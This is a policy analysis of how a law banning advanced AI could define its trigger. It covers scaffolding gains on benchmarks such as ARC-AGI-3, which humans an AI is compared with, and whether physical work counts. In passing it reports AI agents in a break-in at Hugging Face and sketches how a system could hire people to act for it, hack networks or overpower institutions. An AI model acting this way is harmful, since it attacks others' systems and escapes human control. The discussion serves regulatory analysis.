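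The regulator also has to choose the harness, for the same reason that companies shouldn't choose the tasks. OpenAI advertises the 99.9 percent score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but under a ban it would have good reason to submit the 62.7 percent score instead.

Neither number is enough to tell whether Astra is better than humans in most domains. The games cover only a small part of what people can do, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike the real world. With its adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect on the games, but Hong found that it still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

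### Arguments for and against counting scaffolding

The main argument for counting scaffolding is that harm comes from whole systems. A bank loses just as much money whether an AI hacker can remember the stolen passwords or has to keep them in a file. In the July break-in at Hugging Face, a message board served as shared memory for OpenAI's agents.

The line between model and scaffolding also moves. *ARC-AGI-3* points out that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason in steps, began as something outsiders added to models such as GPT-3. OpenAI later built the idea into its o1 model. A threshold that excluded scaffolding would not have counted this ability until then, although users could already benefit from it.

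Todd counts missing scaffolding as a limit. When some people told him that current models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and only need the right scaffolding, he replied that building it is a big part of the challenge, and that if nobody has built it, AGI doesn't exist yet. This is a good answer to his question, which was whether AGI had arrived. It is a weaker objection to a ban, because supporters of a ban want it to take effect before a dangerous system exists.

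Todd also argues that some gaps are in raw skill, so scaffolding can't close them. ARC-AGI-3 provides evidence on both sides. Astra's gap on the standard harness was almost entirely due to scaffolding. But on one of Lencevicius's four games, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 6 with the standard harness and only 14 with the adapter. Todd was writing around the time of GPT-5.4, so his claim may need updating for newer models. This test suggests that examiners can do that by adding good scaffolding and measuring how much of the gap remains, though better scaffolding might shrink it further.

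Scaffolding that works on one task can also fail on a similar one. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while they could see only three of the games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but the model still scored 0 on a different game. The foundation also released a "harness" that gets 100 percent on every public game by replaying recorded human solutions. That score reflects the ability of the people who made the recordings, so a regulator could not use it to judge the model.

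Examiners can guard against this by testing the scaffolding on tasks its builders haven't seen. Brittle scaffolding can still be dangerous, though. A model equipped with attack scripts that work only on one hospital's network could still shut down that hospital.

### Tools on both sides

People use tools too. A commenter on Todd's essay wrote that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with Mathematica, a mathematics program. The commenter concluded that any threshold based on human ability is arbitrary unless it specifies the tools.

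A comparison between a person and an AI system is fair if both work unaided or both have the tools of the job. Comparing them unaided suits a test of mental ability, and comparing them with tools suits a test of who can do the work. Comparisons in which only one has tools are misleading. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run its own programs. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict the guards' patrols. Human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, under different conditions from its human tests.

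Misleading comparisons can also favour people. Suppose the example system scored 1.6 in mathematics against professionals who had no software. If software made those professionals 1.7 times as productive and the system got no extra tools, its score would drop to 0.94 and it would no longer be ahead.

AI itself is the most awkward tool to account for in the comparison. If professionals may use the system under test, they can give it the whole job and keep its answer, so the system will hardly ever outperform them by much. The threshold might then never take effect, however capable the system became. The human side therefore needs a fixed set of tools, such as those professionals used before language models were common.

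### How much additions after training can add

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on post-training enhancements such as tools, better prompts and scaffolding. They expressed each gain as the increase in training computation that would have produced the same improvement. Most enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. When an enhancement involved extra training, that training usually cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training run.

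Those estimates are three years old and concern much weaker models. Results from 2026 range from a loss to a more than sixfold gain.

| Model | What changed | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | two existing settings | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | a research harness from NVIDIA | ARC-AGI-3, public games | 13.3% | 85.1% | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) |
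| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | adapter | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | 62.7% | 98.6% | ARC Prize |
| Three models, averaged | a harness that an AI agent revised, using test results | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.6% | 69.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | the same method, without test results | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 75.3% | 69.7% | Wang and colleagues |

The large gains all come from one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. It requires hundreds of moves in an unfamiliar game, so poor memory in the harness hurts performance especially badly. On Terminal-Bench, the starting harness was already good and there was less to fix.

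Some of the highest reported scores are also hard to compare. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. They ran every game with one model, reran any game that scored below 80 with another model or at a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. An ordinary user would have no such score for deciding when to try again. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares Claude Opus 5's result on 25 games, the size of the public set, with its official score of 30.16 percent on the hidden games. The two sets differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize has described the public games as easier than the hidden ones in its paper but harder in its later testing policy.

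### What "easily" could mean

Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't define "easily", but one possible measure is money. A fixed sum would be simple to apply, but a drafter might prefer a share of the original training cost, since a company that spent a billion dollars on a model can afford to improve it. For that company, 1 percent would be $10 million, enough to pay about thirty engineers $300,000 each for a year, and most people wouldn't call that easy. By contrast, Lencevicius's whole study, including thousands of runs of the memory test, used about $750 of model time.

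A rule could also use time, counting any improvement someone could make within thirty days. ARC Prize dates GPT-5.6's official score to 9 July 2026. By the end of that month, OpenAI, NVIDIA's researchers, and Zeng and colleagues had all published much better results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, with Zeng and colleagues reporting 95 percent. The rule would have counted these results, though the builders could study the games in advance and had earlier harnesses to work from.

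Skill may be the best of the three. A drafter could ask whether a competent engineer could make the change with public documentation and no new research. OpenAI's two settings clearly meet that test, because any customer could already turn them on in its product. NVIDIA's harness took specialists to design, so the change probably wasn't easy when its team started work.

But a modification becomes easy once someone publishes it. The Strands harness is open source, so anyone can download it. A model's legal status could therefore change because someone other than the developer published code. This is in a sense unfair to the developer, but the danger to everyone else would have changed too.

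AI systems can also do more of the modifying themselves. In the Strands runs, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games, using little more than basic file and search tools. As models get better at programming, building scaffolding for them will take less human skill, so "easily" will cover more modifications. The evidence on automatic improvement is mixed. On Terminal-Bench, the methods Wang and colleagues tested did no better than giving the original system the same number of attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, the AI scored 80 percent higher when it could revise the harness for each game than when it made repeated attempts with a fixed harness. Wang and colleagues think such methods work best on long, unfamiliar tasks with plenty of feedback. Hacking a live network could be such a task, since the target's responses show whether an attack is working.

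### The example system with scaffolding

Suppose the example system's ten scores describe its model alone, and engineers then add a memory store and a task manager. The score for learning on the job rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and the score for running long projects rises from 0.7 to 1.05.

| Measure | Model alone | With scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Domains ahead of professionals | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
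| Share of economic value | 45% | 60% |
| Geometric mean, ten domains | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean without physical work | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Weakest domain | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Time for the six-day project, alone | 7.2 days | 5.4 days |

The system now passes a "most economically valuable work" threshold that it failed before. Its geometric mean is still just below human level, and its result under a rule based on the weakest domain doesn't change, because a memory store doesn't help with lifting boxes. On the six-day project, the scaffolding helps almost as much as having a professional do the two weak steps. With the professional, the project took 5.3 days.

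Learning on the job improved more than long projects did, but at 0.9 it is still below a professional's level, so it adds nothing to the count or the economic share. The increase from 45 to 60 percent comes entirely from long projects, which gained 0.35 and passed that level. Learning on the job does account for two-thirds of the gain in the geometric mean.

The 60 percent also depends on how reliable the task manager is. If the system drops back to 0.7 whenever the task manager loses track, its average score for long projects is 0.7 + 0.35*q*, where *q* is the share of projects on which the task manager works. That average is below 1.0 unless *q* is at least 86 percent. A task manager that failed on one project in five would put the system back at 45 percent, even though a demonstration of its successes would look convincing.

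If the threshold applies to the bare model, the example system is legal. If it applies to existing systems, the system becomes illegal when someone builds the scaffolding. Under "can easily be modified", it is illegal from the start if a memory store and a task manager count as easy to add. They probably do for most current models, because both are standard parts of commercial products.

### What this means for a halt on training

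A regulator who tested the example system's model on the last day of training would find an economic share of 45 percent and let the company release it. If the scaffolding arrived a year later, the system would pass the threshold with no further training for a halt to stop. A halt would probably speed this up, since companies could move engineers from training new models to improving old ones.

Limits on computing have the same gap. MIRI's proposed caps cover training new models and further training existing ones, but not writing a harness. If the 2023 estimates still held, scaffolding could make a model trained at the cap of 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 5 to 20 times as much computation. To offset this, a drafter would have to lower the cap to between 5 × 10^22 and 2 × 10^23 operations. These figures are rough because the estimates come from particular benchmarks.

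Restricting scaffolding directly would be much harder than restricting training. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, while a harness is ordinary software that a small team can write and share. The developer of a closed model has some control, because it can refuse to keep the model's private reasoning between requests. But in Lencevicius's four games, notes and summaries closed most of the gap without retained reasoning, and an outsider can supply both. The developer of a model with public weights has no such control.

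A regulator could instead test each new model with the best scaffolding built for earlier ones and repeat the tests after release. The first step would detect much of what scaffolding adds, because scaffolding often carries over between models. Zeng and colleagues got similar results with theirs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Repeated tests would detect later improvements, but only after people had started using them, and by then the weights might be public. Setting the threshold below the dangerous level would allow for improvements nobody has thought of yet, but it would also halt some systems that would never have become dangerous.

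A halt on training would still have some effect, because scaffolding can't supply every missing skill. The best evidence is that the models failed some Terminal-Bench tasks on all five attempts, though they might have solved some of these with better scaffolding than Wang and colleagues used.

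## Which humans must be beaten?

A law that specifies which tools people may use when compared with an AI system must also specify which people. The summary from Sanders and Casar refers to "human cognitive performance" but doesn't specify whose. It also doesn't specify whether the system must outperform one person across many domains or a different person in each.

### Two readings of "better than any human"

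Suppose a law covers systems that are "better than any human in most domains". On one interpretation, the specialist reading, an examiner tests the system against the best person alive in each domain. The system meets the threshold if it wins in more than half of the domains.

The other way is to compare the system with one person at a time. The system meets the threshold if, whichever person the examiner picks, it beats that person in more than half of the domains. This is the person-by-person reading.

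In symbols, *sᵢ* is the system's score in domain *i*, *hᵢ* is person *h*'s score in that domain, *n* is the number of domains, and # means "the number of":

Specialist reading: #{ i : sᵢ > hᵢ for every person h } > n/2

Person-by-person reading: for every person h, #{ i : sᵢ > hᵢ } > n/2

The two lines differ only in where "for every person *h*" appears. In the first, the system must beat everybody in the same domains, while in the second, those domains can vary from person to person. A system that passes the first test also passes the second, but one that passes the second may fail the first.

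No human meets the specialist standard, because nobody is the best in the world in six domains out of ten. The person-by-person standard is much easier to meet. Suppose everyone is a typical professional in one domain, with a score of 1.0, and scores 0.3 in the other nine. A system that scored 0.9 in all ten would be slightly worse than a professional in every domain, yet it would beat each of these people in nine.

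The AI researcher Richard Ngo drew the same distinction in *clarifying and predicting agi*. He predicted that AI would outdo any human at writing practical plans, by which he meant "beating any human (across many domains) not beating the best human in each domain". He expected an AI's plans to be better than any one person's when averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey, though a supermarket veteran might still write the best plan for a supermarket.

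If the best specialist in each field is 1.4 times as good as the typical professional, the example system beats the specialists in only three of the ten domains (mathematics, software and factual knowledge), well short of a majority.

If a person scores 1.0 in their own field and 0.3 elsewhere, the system beats them in eight or nine domains. It always loses at physical work, where it scores 0.1 and everyone else scores at least 0.3. It loses a second domain only to people who specialise in learning on the job or running long projects. The system still wins eight or nine domains if each person's best score is raised to 1.4.

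That result assumes that people are weak outside their own field, which isn't true of everyone. The system has three weak domains and is only slightly ahead of professionals in writing and persuasion, at 1.1. A senior trial lawyer might score 1.2 in both, run cases at 0.8 of a project manager's level and learn as fast as anyone. The system would be ahead of her in five of the ten domains, which isn't more than half. One such lawyer would make "for every person" false, so a drafter who wants this reading would do better to write "for 99 percent of adults".

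### When the order stops mattering

If a definition requires a system to beat humans in all domains, both readings set the same requirement. The mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 definition, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, describes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Scher and colleagues' definition also covers "all cognitive tasks".

The specialist and person-by-person readings are equivalent only when the threshold requires the system to outperform humans on all tasks. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with its own champion, who beats the system at that task and no other. The system then outperforms every individual on at least 99 tasks, but there is no task on which it outperforms all humans. The Statement on Superintelligence uses the phrase "all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which most naturally has the specialist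 reading. This system would fail that test completely, though it would pass if the same words were read person by person.

A third formal reading comes from game theory. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) calls an AI superhuman if it outperforms a human player in at least one game, is never outperformed in any, and never plays below the human average in the judgment of experts. A system that scored 1.0 in nine domains and 1.1 in the tenth would meet the first two conditions. The example system fails the second because professionals beat it in three domains. This definition is a floor rule that also requires one win, however small, so the AI doesn't have to win in most domains.

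### From the median adult to whole institutions

The lowest standard in common use is the median adult. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Burnell and colleagues also start from the median, but only among adults who have finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues set the bar somewhat higher, at the well-educated adult.

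Ngo's standard is to beat most human experts on most cognitive tasks, which is close to the standard set by the typical professional in the example and by the professionals in OpenAI's GDPval. He prefers experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. Beating "most humans" at chess mainly means beating people who never play. One could instead compare the system with the median adult after, say, a month's training, but this would require training the adults.

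The "typical professional" across ten domains is a panel of ten people rather than one person, and each is compared with the AI system only in their own field. The percentiles in the Levels of AGI framework refer to the same kind of panel.

Above the individual come teams. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence partly by a comparison with groups of experts, and requires a statistically significant lead in every family of tasks. The lead has to be at least two standard errors:

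average lead / (standard deviation of the leads / √number of tasks) ≥ 2

A statistically significant lead can be small. If a system leads by one point on average and the leads vary across tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the ratio of the average lead to its standard error is 0.5 on 100 tasks and 2 on 1,600, so the same lead is significant only on the longer test. A drafter who wants "significantly outperform" to mean a large margin has to specify the margin.

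For Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and does so perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited tools they could, in the extreme, build a superintelligence and let it do the task. Ngo similarly describes superintelligence as outperforming all 8 billion people working together for a year.

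| Comparator | Assumed level in each domain | Domains in which the example system is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Median adult | 0.3 | 9 |
| Well-educated adult | 0.5 | 8 |
| Typical professional | 1.0 | 7 |
| Professional at the 90th percentile | 1.25 | 4 |
| Best living specialist | 1.4 | 3 |
| Large team of experts | 2.0 | 0 |

The levels are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The system outperforms the human comparator in most domains as long as the comparator's level is below 1.1, so replacing a typical professional with a slightly better one is enough to reverse the verdict.

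Majumdar concludes that "human-level" can't define anything, because people differ too much in ability, schooling, culture and access to tools for "human" to be a fixed reference point. This is a fair objection to a law that just says "humans", but a weaker one if the law names the group, its tools and the percentile, which a drafter could easily do.

### Should the test exclude most people?

People are the only agreed examples of general intelligence, so a test for it that nearly all of them fail is probably flawed. The ordinary-sounding standard "anything a human can do" combines the abilities of Einstein, a concert pianist and a chess grandmaster, and no one has ever had them all. The standard can also mislead, because a critic can describe AGI as a human-level milestone and then point out that current systems are nowhere near it, even though no human is near it either.

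*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) separates two things people mean when they call human intelligence general. One is that an average educated adult can do many different things, and the other is that humanity can produce a specialist in almost anything. The first describes individuals and fits the person-by-person reading, while the second describes the species and fits the specialist reading. An argument that starts with one meaning and ends with the other changes which humans an AI must beat without anyone noticing.

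Goldfeder and colleagues reject both claims. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer plays far better. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little of each. A ban doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because it compares machines with people on things people care about, whether or not doing those things well amounts to generality.

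The better objection to a low bar for a ban is that it compares AI with the wrong opponent. People who want a halt mostly fear losing control of AI, and the obstacles to that are armies, police forces, security teams and regulators. A system slightly better than the median adult at everything couldn't overpower those institutions, just as the median adult couldn't. The UK bill's definition already uses institutions as the opponent, in the phrase "relevant human authorities" that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes. In a 2014 passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, the philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise separates parity with an ordinary human from parity with humanity's combined intellect, and he puts "strong superintelligence" well beyond the latter.

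This is a better reason to define the danger by institutions than to wait until a system can beat one, because software can be copied. A company can run a thousand copies of a system that works at a typical professional's level, and those copies can share what they learn much faster than human colleagues can. Genewein and colleagues note that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances. A system could therefore fall well below the threshold when one copy is compared with one person, even if all the deployed copies together came close to matching an organisation. A fair comparison sets an institution against as many copies as the developer can afford to run.

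If the concern is that people will gradually lose power by losing their jobs, the typical professional is the right comparison, because employers replace workers one job at a time and don't wait for a system that outperforms the best professionals.

### How well people are measured

All these comparisons need scores for people as well as machines. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving both the same instructions, answer format and tools. In practice, people are often tested much less carefully than machines.

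Many researchers recruit people online. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) drew its human baseline from 424 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They answered 18 questions each on average in about 53 minutes, or three minutes a question, and were paid £15 an hour. They could use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely only on AI. Allowing AI may be reasonable in a study of how people and AI work together, but a regulator could not use the scores to measure how well people perform without AI, let alone experts.

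Whether ordinary recruits are a suitable baseline depends on the task. *GAIN* (2026) tests whether language models comply, deviate or ask someone senior when a rule gets in the way of a goal. Its human baseline comes from online workers aged 23 or over with job experience, which seems about right for decisions that ordinary employees make. Seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios. With 8,400 decisions, the overall averages should be precise, but one person changing their mind can reverse the majority in a single scenario.

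Experts are harder to find. For a medical diagnosis task, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) recruited doctors through Prolific and could get only 20 for each version of the experiment. The doctors earned $2 plus ten cents for every correct answer, and without AI they were right 74 percent of the time. The researchers excluded anyone who scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, in case they had lied about being doctors. This also removes any real doctors who did badly, which raises the baseline, so a regulator would have to check medical licences instead.

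*SciPredict* (2026), which asks people and models to predict the results of scientific experiments, had a better human baseline. Of the people in it, 74.4 percent had doctorates, and the researchers matched each person's expertise to the questions. The published percentages fit a group of 39 people, seven of them physicists. A group that size is enough to estimate a rough average, but not how well the best experts would do. If the 39 were a random draw from their fields, the chance that they included anyone from the top 1 percent would be only about one in three.

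Identifying the best human is a serious difficulty for the specialist reading. Burnell and colleagues avoid using the highest score in a sample because its uncertainty is hard to estimate. Chess and Go have ranked champions, so *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) can list AlphaGo at the 99th percentile of skilled adults and the chess program Stockfish above all humans, but nobody knows who the world's best persuader is. Benchmarks often use the best of the people they recruited instead. *TasteVal* (2026) had 24 paid and prepared experts and took the best of at least two attempts at each task. The better of two randomly chosen experts is on average only at about the 67th percentile of experts.

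The people an AI is compared with also have to be trying. *ChatBench* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots to answer test questions, ran one pilot without rewards for correct answers and another with them. Average accuracy on the mathematics questions was higher with rewards in 19 of 27 comparisons. If rewards made no difference and the comparisons were independent, 19 or more would favor rewards less than 3 percent of the time. But the comparisons weren't independent, and people answered alone in only nine of them. The researchers judged the effect to be small. It might be larger in a task that takes a day of hard thought, where people have more effort to withhold.

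*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to publish at least how much time the human participants had and what resources they could use. Poorly motivated or equipped participants set the bar too low, which makes a model look more dangerous than it is. In the standard's example wording, experts average 62 percent, with a confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3. A model that scored 65 percent would beat that average, but nobody could be confident that it was better than the experts.

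Small errors of this kind can change whether a system meets the threshold. Suppose the professionals in the example were tired and underpaid, and scored 10 percent below what they could do. Correcting for this multiplies all the system's scores by 0.9. Writing and persuasion drop from 1.1 to 0.99, so the system is ahead in five domains of ten instead of seven. It no longer meets a "most domains" threshold, although its own performance has not changed.

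The person-by-person reading requires testing the same people in every domain. Most baselines give each person a small share of the questions and average the results, so they can't show how many domains the system wins against any one person. Testing enough people in every domain would be expensive but possible. To be 95 percent sure that a system beats at least 99 percent of adults in most domains, an examiner would need 299 randomly chosen adults to take the whole set of tests, and the system would have to beat every one of them in most domains.

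### Early and late triggers

The person-by-person reading works well as an early trigger, because a system can meet it while specialists still outperform it in every field. Those specialists can check its work, find its mistakes and take over from it. This reading can also be tested with ordinary volunteers. A threshold set at the median adult works in much the same way.

This reading may trigger the threshold too early. A system that scores 0.9 in everything is arguably just a useful assistant. Current systems probably already meet the standard on a list of purely mental domains. Few individuals could match the range of work that Fable 5.2 did for Mollick. A drafter who chooses this reading should expect it to halt existing systems.

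Lord Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, wants to act at a similar stage but with a milder measure. In a debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, he used DeepMind's levels and placed general AI at the first level, which he equated with an unskilled person. He thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, but he wanted the government to consult on regulating the next level, which he expected the next generation of models to reach.

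Comparing AI with specialists suits a late trigger, and comparing it with institutions suits an even later one. A system that outperforms the best people alive in most fields probably does so in some that matter for security, and those people are the ones a government would ask for help. The comparison with institutions is nearly impossible to run. If the group of experts that Genewein and colleagues imagine had 20,000 members, each costing $200,000 a year, ten years of their work on one problem would cost $40 billion. Like MIRI's definition, this comparison can be used to state a law's purpose but not as its trigger. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) reserves "superintelligence" for AI that can do what no collection of humans can, but proposes stopping well before that, at AI that autonomously does roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level.

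The time between the two kinds of trigger depends partly on how far the best specialists are ahead of ordinary professionals. If the gap is 1.4, as in the example, the time is not very long. The example system now beats the specialists in three domains. If all its scores rose by 27 percent, it would beat them in five, and a 28 percent rise would take it to seven, because writing and persuasion would both pass 1.4. In mathematics or software, where the best people may be many times better than the typical professional, the gap would take longer to close.

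## Do physical tasks count?

A law that specifies its human comparator must also specify whether physical tasks count. Physical work is the example system's worst domain by far, with a score of 0.1. If a drafter removes it from the list of domains, two of the system's results change from fail to pass.

| Measure | With physical work | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Domains ahead of professionals | 7 of 10 | 7 of 9 |
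| Geometric mean | 0.86 | 1.10 |
| Share of economic value | 45% | 64% |

The economic share rises because the same 45 points of weight are now divided by 70 instead of 100. The plain count gives a majority either way.

### From making coffee to using a computer

According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first meant a machine that could do anything a person can, such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind the rest of computing, most of the field narrowed the definition to tasks people do at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones among those.

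The cognitive definition of AGI is older than some of the definitions it is supposed to have replaced. *Position*, the paper that introduced the Levels of AGI (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. In 2001 Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel began to popularise the term for machines that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. The best-known tests that involve physical work came later. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. In 2010 Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested sending a machine into an average American home to make a cup of coffee.

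People around OpenAI, though, do seem to have retreated from counting physical tasks. Andrej Karpathy, who worked there in its early days, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI originally meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He called dropping physical tasks "the first concession that people make", and a major one. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and their colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, and infer that the company doesn't mean its Charter to require robots. The closure is weak evidence of what the Charter meant when it was written in 2018, and physical work such as roofing is plainly economically valuable.

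The best principled reason for excluding physical tasks comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to measure the mind and not the body. Someone who is paralysed can still be a mathematician, for example. But Hendrycks and colleagues also describe their subject as human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and warn that their test doesn't directly predict automation, so their reason doesn't justify excluding physical tasks from a threshold about work.

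Morris and colleagues gave weaker reasons for excluding physical tasks in 2023. They wrote that most definitions already focused on non-physical tasks and that AI's physical abilities seemed to be lagging. A lag would lead us to expect systems to fail the physical part of a test, but it doesn't justify removing that part. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, call the exclusion "unexplained", which is slightly unfair given these reasons. They are more convincing when they point out that physical tasks seem no harder to test than others, and that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgment.

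The mind and body are also hard to separate in practice, because controlling a hand is partly a mental skill. When a robot fails a task, examiners could check whether the AI or the hardware is responsible by having a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can fold laundry with it and the AI can't, the problem is the AI's control of the robot.

Mollick doesn't claim a principled reason for limiting his definition to intellectual tasks done at a computer. He acknowledges that it leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where computer use is only one task among many. He calls the result a limited form of AGI. Slow progress in robotics doesn't justify excluding interpersonal work, and a ban that used his definition might not cover persuasion, one of the abilities people fear most. If physical work and persuasion are both excluded, the example system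 is ahead in six of the remaining eight domains, which together account for 58 percent of the remaining economic value.

Economists have mostly counted physical work. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AGI makes it feasible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute on what work will remain for people defines AGI as machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people.

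### How much work needs no body

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, used O\*NET surveys of nearly 1,000 US occupations to identify those that can be done at home. They ruled out any occupation that met at least one of fifteen conditions, such as spending most of the day walking or repairing machinery. The remaining occupations accounted for 37 percent of US jobs and 46 percent of all wages.

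Suppose a system with no body outperformed people in every job that can be done at home and in no others. Those jobs account for 46 percent of pay, so the system would just miss a "most economically valuable work" threshold. If the law counted only those jobs, the system would need to be ahead on just over half of that 46 percent, or about 23 percent of all pay. On these figures, software alone could meet the threshold only if the law left out physical work.

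The margin is thin, however, and it varies by place. Jobs that can be done at home account for 66 percent of wages in San Jose and 34 percent in Fort Myers, Florida, so the same system would do "most" work in San Jose but not in Fort Myers. In Mexico and Turkey, people could do fewer than a quarter of jobs at home. Dingel and Neiman also consider 37 percent an upper bound. Their method counts nearly all American teachers as able to work from home, and counting them as unable to would lower the figure by about six percentage points.

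Later estimates use different units. Epoch AI had GPT-4o label every task in O\*NET as remote or not. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether developers could build a digital environment for training an AI on them, and gives a zero to any task that irreducibly requires a body. The McKinsey report *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) divides working hours by the abilities they require. The Federal Reserve's *The Ability to Work Remotely* (2021) tracks occupations that need no physical presence. *What Makes Work from Home Work?* (Nestoriak and Oh, 2025) uses a government survey of whether employers permit telework, excluding temporary pandemic arrangements.

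| Source | What it counts | Share in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Yee and colleagues | hours that need no physical abilities | about 65% |
| *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* | tasks that don't require a body | 56% |
| Federal Reserve | workers in occupations that need no physical presence, early 2020 | 42% |
| Dingel and Neiman | jobs that people could do entirely at home | 37% |
| Epoch AI | tasks that people could do remotely | 34% |
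| Nestoriak and Oh | workers whose employers permit telework, 2018–2022 | 11% |

Much of the spread comes from confusing physical work with work that must be done in person. A receptionist does little physical work but has to be at the desk. In Dingel and Neiman's data, working directly with the public is the condition that most often rules out an occupation as remote work by itself, and it may take no strength or dexterity. Excluding "physical work" therefore keeps about two-thirds of American working hours, while limiting the list to remote work keeps about a third of tasks.

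Remote tasks are also spread across jobs that need someone on site. In Epoch AI's data, only 13 percent of occupations can do all five of their most important tasks remotely. The labels need checking too. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) ranks pharmacy technicians among the five occupations most exposed to AI, but its author suspects this is an error because the models' scores differed more for that job than for any other.

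McKinsey's estimates show that the verdict on the same technology can depend on whether physical work counts. Yee and colleagues calculate that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US working hours, 44 points through software agents and 13 through robots. Agents alone could therefore automate less than half of all hours. If physical hours are excluded, 65 percent of hours remain, and agents could automate 68 percent of those. These figures include technology that has worked only in a laboratory, and they measure whether a machine could do the work, not whether it would outperform people.

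### Why a ban might leave physical work out

Most of the harms that supporters of a ban fear would begin with software. Three of the four precursor skills in the UK draft bill (hacking, manipulation and acquiring money) don't require a physical body. The fourth, developing dangerous technology, usually requires a laboratory.

Counting physical tasks could delay the trigger until robots catch up, long after it is needed. According to Dingel and Neiman, people can do all computing and mathematical jobs at home, along with 97 percent of legal jobs and 87 percent of management jobs. A system could outperform nearly every programmer, lawyer and executive in the country and still surpass people only in jobs that account for less than half of all pay.

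AI might also have large economic effects before robots can do physical work. Epoch AI's essay estimates that automating remote work alone would roughly double US output on pessimistic assumptions and raise it more than tenfold on assumptions the author finds more likely. Part of the evidence comes from the pandemic, when about a third of American workers moved to remote work in 2020. GDP fell by only about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though many people had stopped working altogether. The author concedes that official figures may have missed a fall in quality, as when doctors saw patients by video.

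A system can also get physical work done without doing it itself. Dictators order other people to patrol the streets, and those people obey for pay or out of fear. The example system is slightly better than professionals at persuasion, and a system that can earn money can hire people or rent machines.

### Why it might have to stay in

People can refuse orders. Soldiers have sometimes declined to fire on crowds, and a ruler whose police refuse to work soon loses power. An AI system that depended on hired people would face the same limit on its power, and capable robots would remove that limit.

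Such a system would also need people to keep it running. Data centres need electricity, and *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* lists power-line installers among the five occupations least exposed to AI. This dependence protects people less than it may seem, since a system might need only a few thousand willing technicians, and one that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't need any. Still, it's a reason to think lasting control over a society requires more than mental ability.

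Laboratory work could slow the most worrying kinds of research. Transformer's *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy* compares the problem to batting in baseball, where even an infinitely clever brain would miss some balls because arms can only reach so far. An AI system might design a new virus in an afternoon, but somebody would still have to grow it, and the speed of cell division limits how fast they can do that.

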